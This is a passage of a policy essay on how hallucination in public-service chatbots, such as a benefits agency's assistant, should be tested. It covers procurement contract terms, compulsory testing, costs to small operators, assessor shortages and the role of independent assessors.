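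American bank examiners have begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), published in June. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). A small state agency that has never inspected a chatbot can now start from these shared materials.

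Supervisors also need to be willing to use their powers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent federal policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. She warns that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. Her argument concerns cybersecurity, but an examiner who hesitates to criticise a bank's security will probably also hesitate to criticise its chatbot.

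### What buyers can demand

A buyer can require testing without waiting for a new law. The benefits agency could write these terms into its contract with the operator:

- The operator hands over the number of right, wrong and declined answers for the exact version on offer, with the questions, answers and retrieved entries.
- The agency, or an assessor it chooses, may run its own tests and alter entries in a test copy.
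- The operator gives notice before it changes the model and repeats the tests afterwards.
- The agency makes the final payment only when the chatbot has passed a test on questions that the operator has not seen.

The last term is the most powerful, because the operator then loses money if it has tuned the chatbot to familiar questions.

Governments buy enough software to influence what suppliers offer. In July 2025 a US presidential order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required federal agencies to buy only LLMs that answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The order mainly targeted political bias, and it set no test for either requirement. A supplier could accept both and still deliver a model that invents deadlines, so a contract also has to specify how the buyer will measure truthfulness and acknowledgement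 of uncertainty.

Buyers have less power over a model developer than over the operator. The agency may be one of thousands of customers, and the developer can decline to discuss its training data. In its banking guidance, the Federal Reserve notes that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but says sound practice still includes checking whether a bought-in model is accurate and fit for its purpose. The benefits operator can do that with closed-book, leave-one-out and altered-entry tests, none of which requires access to the model's weights.

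Many buyers also lack the expertise to write such terms or to notice a weak test report. Dalerci and colleagues had the impression that German public bodies rarely used systematic evaluation to choose models. Agencies could share a standard contract and a group of specialists, so that a small town council would ask for the same evidence as a ministry.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory testing argue that operators have little incentive to test, since the operator pays for tests that mostly save claimants money. An operator that tests thoroughly may also launch later than a rival that doesn't.

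Users also cannot fix the problem by going elsewhere, as diners can after a bad meal. If a benefits agency's chatbot wrongly tells a claimant that her appeal deadline has passed, she has no reason to suspect an error, and there is no other agency she can use. She probably asked the chatbot because she could not easily check the answer herself.

Opponents can reply that companies already face growing pressure from lawsuits. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. But the number in 2021 was probably very small, and lawsuits come only after the harm has happened.

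#### Cost to small operators

A test costs about the same however many people use the service. If an outside assessment costs 30,000 euros, the benefits agency, whose claimants ask 40,000 high-stakes questions a year, would pay 75 cents a question. A charity whose chatbot answers 500 such questions a year would pay 60 euros a question, and would probably close the chatbot. Its users might then get no answer, or ask a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't have the charity's documents.

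It would be better to base the duty on the consequences of an error, and to reduce the cost for small operators, than to exempt small organisations. Size is a poor guide to harm, since a small charity that advises people facing deportation can do more damage with one wrong answer than a large shop can with a hundred. The OCC, an American bank supervisor, gave small banks something like an exemption in 2025, when it clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. Its new framework, though, suggests basing banks' controls on the consequences of an error. The FDA reduces the cost for small companies by charging them lower fees.

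Shared tools would also help. IMDA is adding its recommended tests to Project Moonshot, a free toolkit, and is developing question sets on Singapore's law and general facts. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that hospitals using the same models could monitor them together without exchanging patient data, if they all recorded their use of LLMs in a standard form. This would spread the cost, but hospitals would first have to agree on the form and on how many errors should set off an alarm. Even with shared tools, the charity would still need its own questions about its documents.

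#### One threshold for every service

IMDA sets no universal pass mark because services need different levels of accuracy. That variation is a good argument against a legal maximum for hallucinations but a weak one against compulsory testing, because a law could require each operator to choose its own threshold, justify it, publish it and report the result.

The ECB's review suggests that a supervisor can enforce flexible rules like these. When banks could design their own methods, the ECB often ordered them to document, analyse or justify their approach better, and it was more likely to order a change when the rules were more specific. For the few services where one wrong answer can kill someone, a fixed limit may be worth the loss of flexibility.

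#### Box-ticking

Compulsory testing could produce thousands of reports that nobody reads. An operator that tests only to satisfy a law will look for the cheapest test that complies, and the criticism of bank validation shows how a serious check can become a matter of filling in forms. A bad test may even do harm if people trust a poor chatbot because it has a certificate.

An inspector can make this harder by bringing 100 new questions. Even an operator with a perfect file can't prepare the chatbot for questions the operator has never seen. The inspector could also re-mark a random sample of the answers that the operator passed. If 3 percent of those answers were wrong, a sample of 100 would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one error. At two minutes per answer, that check would take less than three and a half hours, far less than the original testing took.

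#### Too few assessors

The Singapore pilot used 16 testing firms. More exist worldwide, but not enough to test everything. If a law required an outside test of 10,000 chatbots, and 16 firms could each complete 40 tests a year, they would need almost 16 years to test every chatbot once. A sudden legal requirement would also attract new firms, some of them incompetent, so someone would have to check the testing firms too.

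This is a strong argument against making every operator hire an assessor straight away. It is a much weaker argument against requiring operators to test in-house and keep the records, with outside inspection of a sample and of the most harmful uses. That requirement also seems the easiest to justify on the present evidence. Nobody has run a trial comparing the error rates of chatbots with and without compulsory testing, so its benefits can only be inferred from banks, medical devices and a few pilots. The inference is most convincing for services like the benefits chatbot, whose users have nowhere else to go and can lose a lot through one wrong answer. A warning and a refund policy are probably enough for a chatbot that recommends garden furniture.

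### Who should check the benefits chatbot?

The operator's own test team should do most of the testing, because only it can repeat the tests after every change. The team's lead should report to someone who is not responsible for the launch date, and should be able to take bad results directly to the agency's director.

The agency should also hire an assessor before the first launch and after any change of model. It should choose the assessor itself, even if the operator pays under the contract. The assessor needs the retrieval records, the 300 entries, and a test copy in which it can remove and alter entries. The assessor should write its own questions from the telephone records and re-mark a sample of the answers the operator passed.

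It should also watch some real claimants use the chatbot. The New Zealand government piloted an AI search assistant with members of the public, and its paper *Humanising the machine* concluded that user research is essential for understanding a new technology's value. A claimant may reveal a problem that no expert would put in a test, for example by reading "you may qualify" as a promise.

An embedded assessor would be more useful at the company that trained the model, where it could examine the model's memory and abstention on behalf of thousands of operators. It makes little sense at a firm that runs one chatbot for one agency. To examine the model this way, the assessor and the developer would have to add hallucination to the agreed scope, and large buyers are in the best position to ask them to.

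The EU's AI Act probably doesn't require a supervisor to approve the chatbot as long as it only explains rules. The agency could still ask the government's auditors to inspect the test records, or volunteer for an inspection by the authority that would supervise the chatbot if it began to assess eligibility. Even if the auditors cannot stop the launch, they can publish a report, and the agency must answer to elected politicians who may read it.

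The director still decides whether to launch. If the operator reports 96.5 percent accuracy on ordinary enquiries and the assessor finds 88 percent on 200 new ones, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The operator may have tuned the chatbot to its own questions, or the assessor may have marked more strictly. The director should delay the launch until they have reviewed the disputed answers together and can tell her which explanation is correct.
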